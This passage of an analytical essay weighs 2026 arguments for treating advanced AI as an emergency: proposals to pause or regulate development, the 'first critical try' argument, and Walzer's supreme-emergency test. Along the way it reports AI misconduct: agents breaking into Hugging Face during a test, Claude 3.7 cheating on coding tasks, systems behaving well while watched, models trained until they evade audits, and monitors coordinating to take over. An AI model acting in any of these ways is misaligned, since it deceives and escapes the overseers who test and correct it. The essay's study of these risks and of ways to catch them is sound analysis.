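The magazine noted that if the Court did rule against the president, he could ignore the ruling in a true emergency, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861 over imprisonment without trial. Lincoln was fighting a civil war on his own soil, and two years later Congress authorised what he had done. A president who defied the Court over a 5 per cent chance of future harm would stretch that precedent a long way. The plan's other limits would also depend on a president who had just disobeyed a court.

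### Plans to slow down

At the start of 2026, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that during the worries of 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people had called for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. By June he was complaining about delay, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

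In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that this was necessary because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his unusually specific warning that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to twelve months. He thought that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two".

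Amodei thought legislation alone would take too long, so he wanted companies to agree on standards while legislators worked. He admitted that some kinds of coordination between competitors were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is a check here because it stops rivals from deciding together how much the public gets.

Amodei turned to legislation in a second essay on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposed law would apply only to companies building the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks whenever they started training such a model or using it internally, submit it to tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help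 build the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. He did not propose numerical thresholds.

Amodei's plan is the most specific of these plans about which checks should remain. He wants Congress to set minimum rules that states can exceed, and he wants courts to keep holding companies liable for careless harm even when the companies have complied with the regulations. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would need clear procedures for blocking a model. An agency that can stop a company's research would still have a great deal of power, but under a statute that courts could interpret.

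Amodei continues to reject a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi found no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. Thezvi also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined, which would show whether his opposition rests more on fear of China or on confidence in the technology.

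Anthropic is already trying some of this itself. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, points out that this wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Diario TI reports that he describes these measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

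Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own statement on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. The threat they name is that people will lose control of the future. Altman gives a rough deadline in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, saying it would be "very bad" if the world treated the next four years like the last four.

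Altman asks for less public authority than Amodei does. In September he said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought government was most clearly needed for dealing with other countries. A voluntary agreement among companies has an advantage, because companies cannot imprison or resettle anybody, and a company that dislikes the agreement can leave. But voters would have no part in deciding how much smarter than people AI may become, and whoever measured that would hold much of the power.

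### Exceptional action and its critics

Researchers who study human extinction disagree about where such reasoning leads. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend responses that do humanity more harm than good. They mainly criticize a set of beliefs they call the techno-utopian approach. Its supporters think the future could contain enormous numbers of happy beings, perhaps digital ones, and that losing this future would be the worst thing that could happen. They conclude that there is an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss, including through "exceptional actions".

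An example shows why this worries Cremer and Kemp. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation spread across our region of the universe could support 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds per century. Suppose a harsh measure cut the risk of losing such a future by one part in a trillion trillion, or 10<sup>-24</sup>. Counting only one century of that future, the measure would save 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive, so almost any sacrifice would look small by comparison.

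The emergency claims about AI mostly don't depend on this arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone now living would die, and Sanders compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose product hurts children. A person with ordinary morals who believed them would want drastic action too. So Cremer and Kemp's objection to the philosophy doesn't apply to these claims, but their point about response risk does, because a plan can do more harm than good whatever moral theory its supporters hold.

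They recommend letting a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking, through deliberation as well as surveys. An emergency may still leave time for this. Britain's citizens' assembly on climate change met over six weekends in early 2020, which would fit inside even Amodei's deadline of six to twelve months.

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to Aschenbrenner on different grounds, applying Sears's argument that fear of a rival defeats cooperation. He thought Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to predict, because Americans try less to negotiate when they believe a race is inevitable. He also thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause without examining it properly.

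Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that the Chinese government might reach superintelligence first, and that cooperation with it may be impossible whatever anyone writes. They also point out that he wanted a lead partly for safety. A country one or two years ahead could spend six extra months making its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. This argument is reasonable if the leading country would use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed.

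Futerman's use of Sears also has a weakness. Sears defines the failure of a common cause partly as a failure to deal with the threat, so the link between nationalist talk and bad outcomes is partly true by definition. This does not affect Futerman's narrower complaint that Aschenbrenner called one path inevitable when others were open.

Oldenburg and Papyshev make a similar charge against nearly every camp in the AI debate. They compared MIRI's statement with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and a text from a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that each group presents the path of technology as more or less fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider. They studied only one text for each group, which is little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The conclusion also fits Amodei poorly, since he began his November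 essay by saying that the risks depend on what companies and governments choose to do.

### Who gains from the warning

Some critics think the AI industry benefits from frightening people. Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts AI executives with the cigarette manufacturers who answered evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes so that politicians neglect the discrimination and deepfakes their products cause today. Warning of catastrophe, he says, also lets them present themselves as the only people able to manage the danger.

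Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Musk called for a moratorium, but none of them stopped work. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised the industry's voluntary rules, and within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed the story was working and kept telling it, and does not think they met in secret to plan this.

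The AI Act does not fit this account well. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a text that included duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, to address what they called systemic risk. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such duties. In this case, talk of catastrophe seems to have brought the largest companies more regulation, and some AI companies had lobbied against the duties.

The question of motive returned in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the delay. Anthropic had told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month". The blogger concedes that a false statement in the filing would carry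 legal risk, so the delay was probably real. It also cost the company little, as the shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, although index funds had to buy them at the time.

Inc. Russia reports that Sam Altman conceded on a podcast that some people had used real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a small group of companies, though he said much of the concern about safety was well founded. Altman runs one of those companies, OpenAI, and may have been thinking of its rivals.

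A company can profit from a true warning, so its profit doesn't show that the warning is false. Asking who would gain from the plan is more useful. Sanders's ban would end the main project of every leading AI company, so it is hard to see his speech as serving them. Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, which a firm trying to shut out newcomers would be unlikely to suggest. But an equal delay for everyone would still tend to keep the leading companies in their current order, and Anthropic is near the front. Aschenbrenner's plan would send enormous sums into chips and power plants, and he went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI.

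### Crying wolf

The Cato Institute objected that Sanders's speech might erode public trust. It accepted that he had invoked no legal powers but thought his language could crowd out more careful discussion. If people hear now that AI is a national emergency, it argued, they may ignore the announcement of a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack. The institute listed earlier alarms that it thought had come to nothing, including fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000 and that GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that now looks basic, was dangerous.

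The Y2K and GPT-2 warnings are weaker examples of false alarms than they look. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm will seem false afterwards. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before 2000, and engineers still disagree about how much would have failed otherwise. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months and then released it, which is how a cautious company ought to behave when it doesn't know the risks.

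The complaint has more force against claims with dates. If no botnet has caused enormous damage by September 2027, Amodei will have to explain why, although he could reasonably say that the slowdown helped. Aschenbrenner's prediction for 2027 will also be tested soon. Yudkowsky and Soares have given no date, so a year without catastrophe can't refute them or show their listeners that the alarm was exaggerated.

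Cato worries mainly about government power, and it wants people to settle now how to limit that power if a president ever declares an emergency over AI. Sanders could accept that without giving up anything in his bill, because he is asking for a law, not an emergency declaration.

### The plans side by side

The amount of danger a speaker sees does not predict how many checks on power they would set aside. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die and still want governments to ratify a treaty, though they would use force against countries that refuse. The New Republic put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and was willing to let a president ignore the Supreme Court. A speaker can also change plans while making the same claim, as Amodei did when he moved from agreements between companies in September to a detailed law in November.

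| Plan | Threat named | Time said to remain | Power requested | Checks bypassed | Checks kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: worldwide halt | Superintelligence kills everyone | No date; stop now | Treaty control of chips and research, with force as a last resort | Consent of countries that refuse; freedom to publish | Ratification by the countries that join |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Loss of human control, as well as lost jobs | No date; immediate action | A law that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence | None | Congress, president's veto, courts, later repeal |
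| Aschenbrenner: the Project | China gets superintelligence first | AI researchers by 2027, superintelligence soon after | Government-led merger of the leading companies' work | Press and most legislators, through secrecy; some permitting rules | Elections; funding by Congress |
| Trump: Genesis Mission | Loss of a technology race | 270 days to show a working platform | Orders to the president's own departments | None | Congress's control of money; revocation by a later president |
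| The New Republic: emergency directors | "Godlike" AI in private hands; 5 per cent chance of extinction | Perhaps years, but "already 1939" | Presidential emergency; government directors on company boards | Prior approval by Congress; the Supreme Court if it objects | One-year expiry; reports to Congress, which could override |
| Amodei: slower pace | AI that escapes control or builds its successors unaided | Serious damage possible in 6 to 12 months from September 2026 | Legal power to block or delay models; agreements between companies | Antitrust law, for some agreements | Congress, courts, stricter state laws, liability |
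| Altman and Brockman: limits on superintelligence | People lose control of the future | The next four years matter most | Limits that companies agree among themselves | Legislatures; possibly antitrust law | Each company's freedom to leave |

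## The argument that humanity gets only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work on superintelligence because they think nobody would survive to repair the first serious mistake. Engineers usually make dangerous inventions safe by building them, watching them fail and building better ones. If superintelligence rules that out, people have a reason to treat it differently from boilers or aircraft. Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

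1. At some point AI systems will hold a decisive strategic advantage for the first time, meaning a position from which they could disempower humanity if they tried.
2. Evidence that people gather before then may not show how the systems will behave once they hold it.
3. If the systems did disempower humanity, nobody could undo it.
4. So the first such moment is a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.
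5. So people cannot rely on ordinary trial and error.
6. So they must settle a plan in advance and impose it on everyone.

Yudkowsky has defended the argument up to the loss of trial and error. His critics mostly attack the claim about early evidence. The step from there to an imposed plan is weaker, and that step could loosen checks on power.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that appears on the site of his institute, MIRI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most mental work.) He wrote that humanity has to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the aims its makers intend, on the "first critical try", the first time a system with the wrong aims could kill everyone. He thought researchers would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked if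 they had unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky wrote that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but gave several reasons why it might mislead them. Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then marking that as a mistake, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only in very capable systems. A system that understands it is being watched may also behave well until it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky guessed, acknowledging his ignorance, that this sort of deception would show up when about half of the problems had appeared, leaving the rest to emerge after developers could no longer trust what they saw.

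His standard for success was lower than people often suppose. He wrote that he would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026, complaining that people at AI companies kept mishearing him. He built *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* around three failures. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

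The builders of the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976, knew something might go wrong, so they designed it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, and nobody regained contact. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a mechanism for correcting mistakes can fail too.

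NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight and then exploded. NASA understood the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but its tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months in space.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. The French left the Ardennes forest lightly defended. In Yudkowsky's account, they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France surrendered the following month. Yudkowsky imagines a French official arguing in 1929 that war offers many tries, because a country doesn't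 fall when one soldier does. He compares the country to a company that can redesign its shoes as often as it likes but usually gets one chance to survive.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes a surprise of the same kind. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the blast. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

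These cases show that good theory and careful testing can still leave a fatal gap, but like Scott's disasters, they include only failures. Viking 1 had worked for six years on a mission planned for 90 days. Germany's attack through the Ardennes was also a gamble it could hardly have repeated, and it succeeded, so we can infer little about the odds from having only one chance.

Most of the failures weren't critical tries for the organisations behind them, either. The United States went on testing hydrogen bombs, and in 1996 NASA launched another Mars orbiter with copies of several instruments lost with Mars Observer. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity survived that loss, but he thinks a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

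### Four ways AI systems could gain the advantage

In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the phrase "first critical try" covers more than its users intend. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker won't get another if the water is poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. On this view, alarm has to be justified by the chance of failure and by how little the available evidence shows, not just by calling something a critical try.

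Carlsmith also pointed out that people sometimes get very hard things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. They prepared in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they needed. The dispute over AI is about whether developers can prepare for it in the same way.

He then asked who exactly would be able to disempower humanity, and distinguished four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

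| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How people might avoid it | What disaster would still require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI agent without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent | That agent tries |
| Coordination | A group of agents able to work together | Rely less on AI to guard against AI; deny agents the means to coordinate | The group agrees to try |
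| Short-term correlation | Agents that seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Very hard, since cutting off communication is not enough | Many agents try within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | Agents that seek power separately over a longer period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next | Many agents try and people fail to keep up |

Carlsmith thought people should work to ensure that no single agent ever gains a unilateral advantage, but he was less hopeful about preventing groups of AI systems from gaining a collective one. A government that faces a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent defender, and a company that can't follow what its AI system is doing may need another system to watch it. These defenders and monitors could take over if they all joined the systems they were guarding against. They would need a way to coordinate, so he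 suggested research into how AI systems coordinate and how to prevent it.

This affects the choice between plans based on emergency claims. A plan like Aschenbrenner's, which would put the most advanced work into one secure project, seems to make a unilateral advantage more likely. Several competing projects would make it less likely but would put many capable agents into the world at once. Carlsmith also noted that a war or natural disaster could lead many AI systems to seek power at the same time, because each would then have a better chance of succeeding. A real emergency of the kind Scott described could therefore bring on the AI emergency that people fear.

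People may not notice when the critical try arrives. An AI system's chance of taking over is a matter of degree, so there might be a series of systems, each a little more likely to succeed than the last. "One try" is a misleading name for this, because people would go on building systems after surviving the first, and would have to survive them all. If each new system carried a 1 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one across 50 systems would be about 61 per cent. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and halved with every system, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent.

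The argument may hold even if AI systems have no decisive advantage. In a reply to Carlsmith, one reader suggested that people might start a process they could stop, then fail to stop it because stopping would mean giving up too much. That would be more a failure of checks than of engineering.

### What earlier failures can teach

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, accepted that there would be a critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objected that Yudkowsky often blurred this claim with a much stronger one, that experiments and failures before that try could teach developers nothing about alignment. Christiano thought they could teach a great deal, since researchers can build small models that go wrong in relevant ways and can try to meet standards for understanding what happens inside a system. He also doubted that developers would face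 a sudden leap from safe to dangerous conditions, because they train systems continuously as capability rises. He expected that before any system could overpower people, slightly weaker ones would be speeding up research, including alignment research.

He also answered the point that deception hides half the list of problems. If researchers can't solve deception, they will fail regardless of the other problems, and if they can, they will be able to see the later problems and work on them.

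Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had written a similar list of objections for himself before he read Christiano's. He thought Yudkowsky downplayed trial and error on non-critical attempts when he talked about a first critical try. For example, AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers chances to catch them. Marks added that companies might have to solve some alignment problems to sell their products, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

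Christiano was less hopeful about the market. He expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures would not force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem "vastly harder". If he is right, someone other than customers needs the authority to tell a company to stop.

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky's 2026 post. His defenders answered that he had never denied that people could learn, and had only asked whether they would learn enough. One compared his critics to someone who hears a painter ask whether this month's sales will cover the rent and replies that selling paintings brings in money.

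That is a fair answer, but the two sides still disagree about how much a lesson from a weaker AI system applies to a stronger one, and neither the Maginot Line nor Viking 1 settles that. Conditions always differ between a test and the real thing, yet a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, as one critic put it. Yudkowsky's side has to show that the differences between weak and strong AI are the kind that would keep such lessons from applying.

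The best reason to think humanity gets only one try is that an AI system's incentives change once people can no longer stop it. In a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine somebody testing a co-worker's fitness to be dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. He would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour would show little about what he would do with an army.

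An alignment researcher replied that AI systems would get real responsibilities in stages, like a mayor who runs a province before running a country, and that any failures would grow along the way. For everything to look fine until the end, the systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He thought people were more likely to get many tries and fail at all of them.

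The record so far partly supports both sides. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people were able to study what had gone wrong. But a critic of the companies described how they could waste such chances. In this account, a company notices a problem but underinvests in it until it starts to hurt the product. The company then applies a fix that makes the problem rarer and harder to detect, and moves on to a more capable model. An outsider could check whether a particular company behaves this way without waiting for superintelligence.

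### Catching and correcting

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy that deliberately relies on trial and error. The company wants many largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model so that developers can correct it, because it does not expect to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given training method will work.

Developers first train a model, then fine-tune it by training it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they audit it by looking for signs of bad intent in its internal workings and running a range of tests to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning and try again. Once the warning signs stop, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the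 problem looks intractable. In one early example, Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

The strategy depends on the claim that some known technique would reveal a dangerous model before it did unrecoverable harm. Anthropic says that no single method is reliable enough, but about half a dozen good ones should catch any plausible early system that performs at the level of a human expert.

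It also acknowledges that the tests become less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers adjust a model until it passes, they risk selecting one that evades the tests. How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests catch 95 per cent of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, then of 100 runs about 50 aligned models and 2.5 misaligned ones pass, so roughly one passing model in 21 is misaligned. If only 5 runs in 100 produce an aligned model, 5 aligned models and 4.75 misaligned ones pass, so almost half of the passing models are misaligned. A long run of failures should therefore make developers more suspicious of the model that finally passes, even if the tests are still as reliable as they were at the start.

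The greatest limit is the capability of the systems being tested. Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, since these might get around the tests in ways no human tester could imagine. It hopes that earlier, trustworthy systems will by then be doing much of the safety research.

The bumpers strategy therefore gives developers better tools and perhaps more warning as they approach the critical try, but it does not refute the argument that there is one. Developers can rewind a model only while they control the machines it runs on, just as NASA could correct Viking 1 only while its antenna pointed the right way. The strategy also needs competitors and regulators to leave developers enough time to repeat the loop, a condition that is as much political as technical.

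### A single try and a deadline

One participant in the 2026 discussion asked whether *every* extinction threat gives humanity only one try, and offered an asteroid as an example. Another replied that an asteroid is better understood as a deadline. If it is far enough away, people can launch a mission to deflect it and, if that fails, launch another, but if it is too close they may not have time for even one. Stopping it becomes a critical try if the only defence is a shield near the Earth, because nobody can find out whether the shield works until the asteroid arrives.

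Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence will arrive only if somebody builds it. If people get only one try but can decline to make it, they have reason to wait and prepare. To call the situation an emergency, one must show that there is a deadline, which would be a reason to hurry. The fact that a mistake would be final does not show that.

In 2022, Yudkowsky distinguished having only one try from having a deadline, and thought that humanity faced both. He based the deadline on competition, estimating that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A company can choose whether to launch a superintelligence, but for everyone else the launch is much more like an asteroid, a danger they didn't choose. The case for urgency therefore depends on how soon somebody could build such a system and how hard it would be to stop them, neither of which follows from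 the one-try argument.

### From one try to an imposed plan

The one-try argument settles little about what to do. Yudkowsky has used it to support two nearly opposite plans, one in which a private laboratory overpowers its rivals and one in which governments agree to stop. In 2022 he thought that deciding not to build AGI would not work, and that whoever first had a powerful system they could trust would need to use it for some "pivotal" act that stopped everybody else. His example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip that most advanced AI runs on. He said he was not advocating this, only showing how much power such an act would take. By 2025 he and Soares were proposing a halt by treaty.

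Christiano objected to the pivotal act partly on political grounds. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their survival. He thought that preferring this route to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about how governments work, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough to justify that confidence. He also denied that any one act had to be decisive, because well-aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up resources that a dangerous system could otherwise exploit.

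A critical try is a good reason to prepare, but a plan fixed in advance is only one kind of preparation, and the Maginot Line shows the risk of relying on one. France spent eleven years and an enormous sum preparing for a war that it predicted wrongly. (Some historians add that the forts did much of what their builders wanted, by pushing the German attack north.) In May 1940, France lacked the means to respond once the prediction failed. When Winston Churchill flew to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was, the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told him there was none.

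Viking 1 is a similar warning, since a central team confidently sent a command that cut off its own ability to send another. A government makes the same kind of mistake when it closes the newspapers that would report its plan's failure or cancels the election that would reverse it. Soviet officials removed a similar check when they broke up the village commune during collectivization. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep elections, but their proposed ban on publishing some AI research carries a milder form of the same risk.

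A sweeping plan that people cannot reverse is therefore also a critical try. A worldwide halt could fail in ways that would be hard to recover from. One country might build superintelligence in secret while the countries that obeyed the treaty lost the expertise to notice. Enforcement might start a war between nuclear powers. The authority that controlled the chips might keep its power after the danger had passed and use the chips to watch everybody. By the one-try argument's reasoning, an authority's good behavior as a small pilot project, when governments could still close it, is not a reason to trust it once they can't.

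Supporters of a halt can reply, with good reason, that extinction is final, while people have so far outlived every tyranny and replaced many bad treaties. If a bad halt and a bad launch were equally likely, a sensible person would choose the halt. But they may not be equally likely, and a tyranny with AI surveillance might last much longer than past ones did. A bad halt would also be final for anyone killed in a war over enforcing it.

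Some plans to stop AI can be reversed. If Sanders and Casar's ban proved a mistake, it could be repealed, and the country would have lost time and perhaps its lead. Irreversibility is also an argument against the companies, because a company that launches a superintelligence commits everybody to a critical try without asking them.

Preferring reversible policies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a halt that any country can leave at will may collapse when it is needed. Someone who sincerely believes humanity gets only one critical try has a reason to want a treaty that is hard to escape. But a treaty could make it hard for a member to cheat in secret and still let the members end it together, or require them to renew it. Inspectors who count chips make secret cheating harder, and their work doesn't require a permanent treaty.

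### What each side can fairly claim

People who warn of a single try can fairly say that a company's good record with weaker systems does not prove that a superintelligence would be safe. Christiano agrees that the critical try has to go right, and Anthropic agrees that its own tests will probably stop being adequate. These points, along with the option of not building a superintelligence yet, make a good case for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch one. They do not show that failure is nearly certain. Yudkowsky believes it is, but his belief rests on separate claims about how hard alignment is, which analogies with spacecraft can't establish.

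Their critics are right that developers can learn from failures that don't kill anyone, and that people might prevent any single system from gaining a decisive advantage. But they are wrong to treat this as an answer to the argument, because many safe tries with weaker systems don't make a try with a stronger one safe. A company that relies on catching its mistakes should say beforehand what would make it stop. Anthropic says it would change plans if its attempts kept failing in consistent ways, but not how many failures that would take.

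## Whether advanced AI meets the test of an emergency

The one-try argument doesn't establish when the danger will arrive, so anyone who calls AI an emergency today still has to show that it is near as well as grave. The political philosopher Michael Walzer set the same two conditions for a "supreme emergency", in which he thought a government might be right to do something normally forbidden.

### Walzer's test

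Winston Churchill used the phrase in 1940 for the threat that Nazi Germany posed to Britain. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer concluded, hesitantly, that for a while this threat could justify bombing German cities to kill civilians, because it was imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He thought the emergency had passed by the middle of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war. His argument therefore does not justify the heaviest bombing, which came later.

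Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, stresses that the exemption is narrow and covers only attacks necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. For AI, this necessity requirement adds a third condition, that ordinary procedure cannot avert the harm. Walzer similarly thought that countries considering a first strike should prefer measures short of war whenever those promised to be nearly as effective.

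Walzer was asking when a government may deliberately kill innocent people, and most plans for AI are far less drastic. His test is too strict for a ban that Congress passes in the usual way, because a legislature may outlaw a product for much weaker reasons. The test suits plans that would defy a court, keep legislators uninformed or attack another country.

Walzer also had an enemy in mind. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the doctrine can cover threats that nobody intends, such as a plague. He imagines poor farmers who don't know that their way of life is about to release a deadly flu. Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine could apply to them, but he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. One of his worries is that Walzer forbids only actions that would cause an even worse disaster, and people in the chaos of an emergency can't easily tell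 which actions those are. AI companies fall between Hitler and the farmers, since they don't mean to hurt anyone but have heard the warnings.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises another problem in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* by asking whether a country's enemies could use the same argument. If imminent superintelligence justifies American sabotage of a Chinese data centre, it also justifies Chinese sabotage of an American one. Anyone who applies the test to AI should be willing to let a rival government apply it too.

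### How likely a catastrophe is

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to machines, would be grave enough to count as an emergency. The dispute is about how likely these outcomes are, which the test also has to consider. *The moral black hole* (Sandin and Wester, 2009) examines the claim that extraordinary measures are justified to prevent an emergency because it can break down morality itself. The paper finds that basing this claim on the mere possibility of such a breakdown leads to problems similar to those of Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite reward made it rational to believe in God, and critics reply that the same reasoning would support any religion that promised enough. Calling advanced AI an emergency because of the mere possibility of extinction would invite the same objection.

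The largest survey with a published method comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking people for such a probability inflates the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group asked the question in four ways and got a median of 5 per cent from three of them and 10 per cent from the other. That reasonably answers a complaint about wording, but it doesn't show that the researchers had any good basis for their numbers.

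People who work on existential risk give higher figures. At a meeting on the subject in February 2026, the median estimate among the 59 participants who shared their answers was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have probably thought about the question longer than most machine-learning researchers, but they also chose this work because they were worried.

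Some individuals give higher estimates over shorter periods. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published the 50 per cent estimate in November as a warning to his loved ones. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15 per cent. In November he described the odds as something like a coin toss if the laboratories build as fast as they can. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had said in 2024 that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20 per cent. After hearing Christiano, he said he would pass the warning on to a group of government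 leaders.

Christiano's two figures may be consistent, because the second is conditional on full speed. If both cover the same three years, and he thought the risk was 50 per cent at full speed and zero otherwise, an overall risk of 15 per cent would imply a 30 per cent chance of full speed. The implied chance would be lower than that, because he also said that the risk stays exceptionally high with realistic policies. A listener who remembers only "coin toss" will miss the condition, which a government could change.

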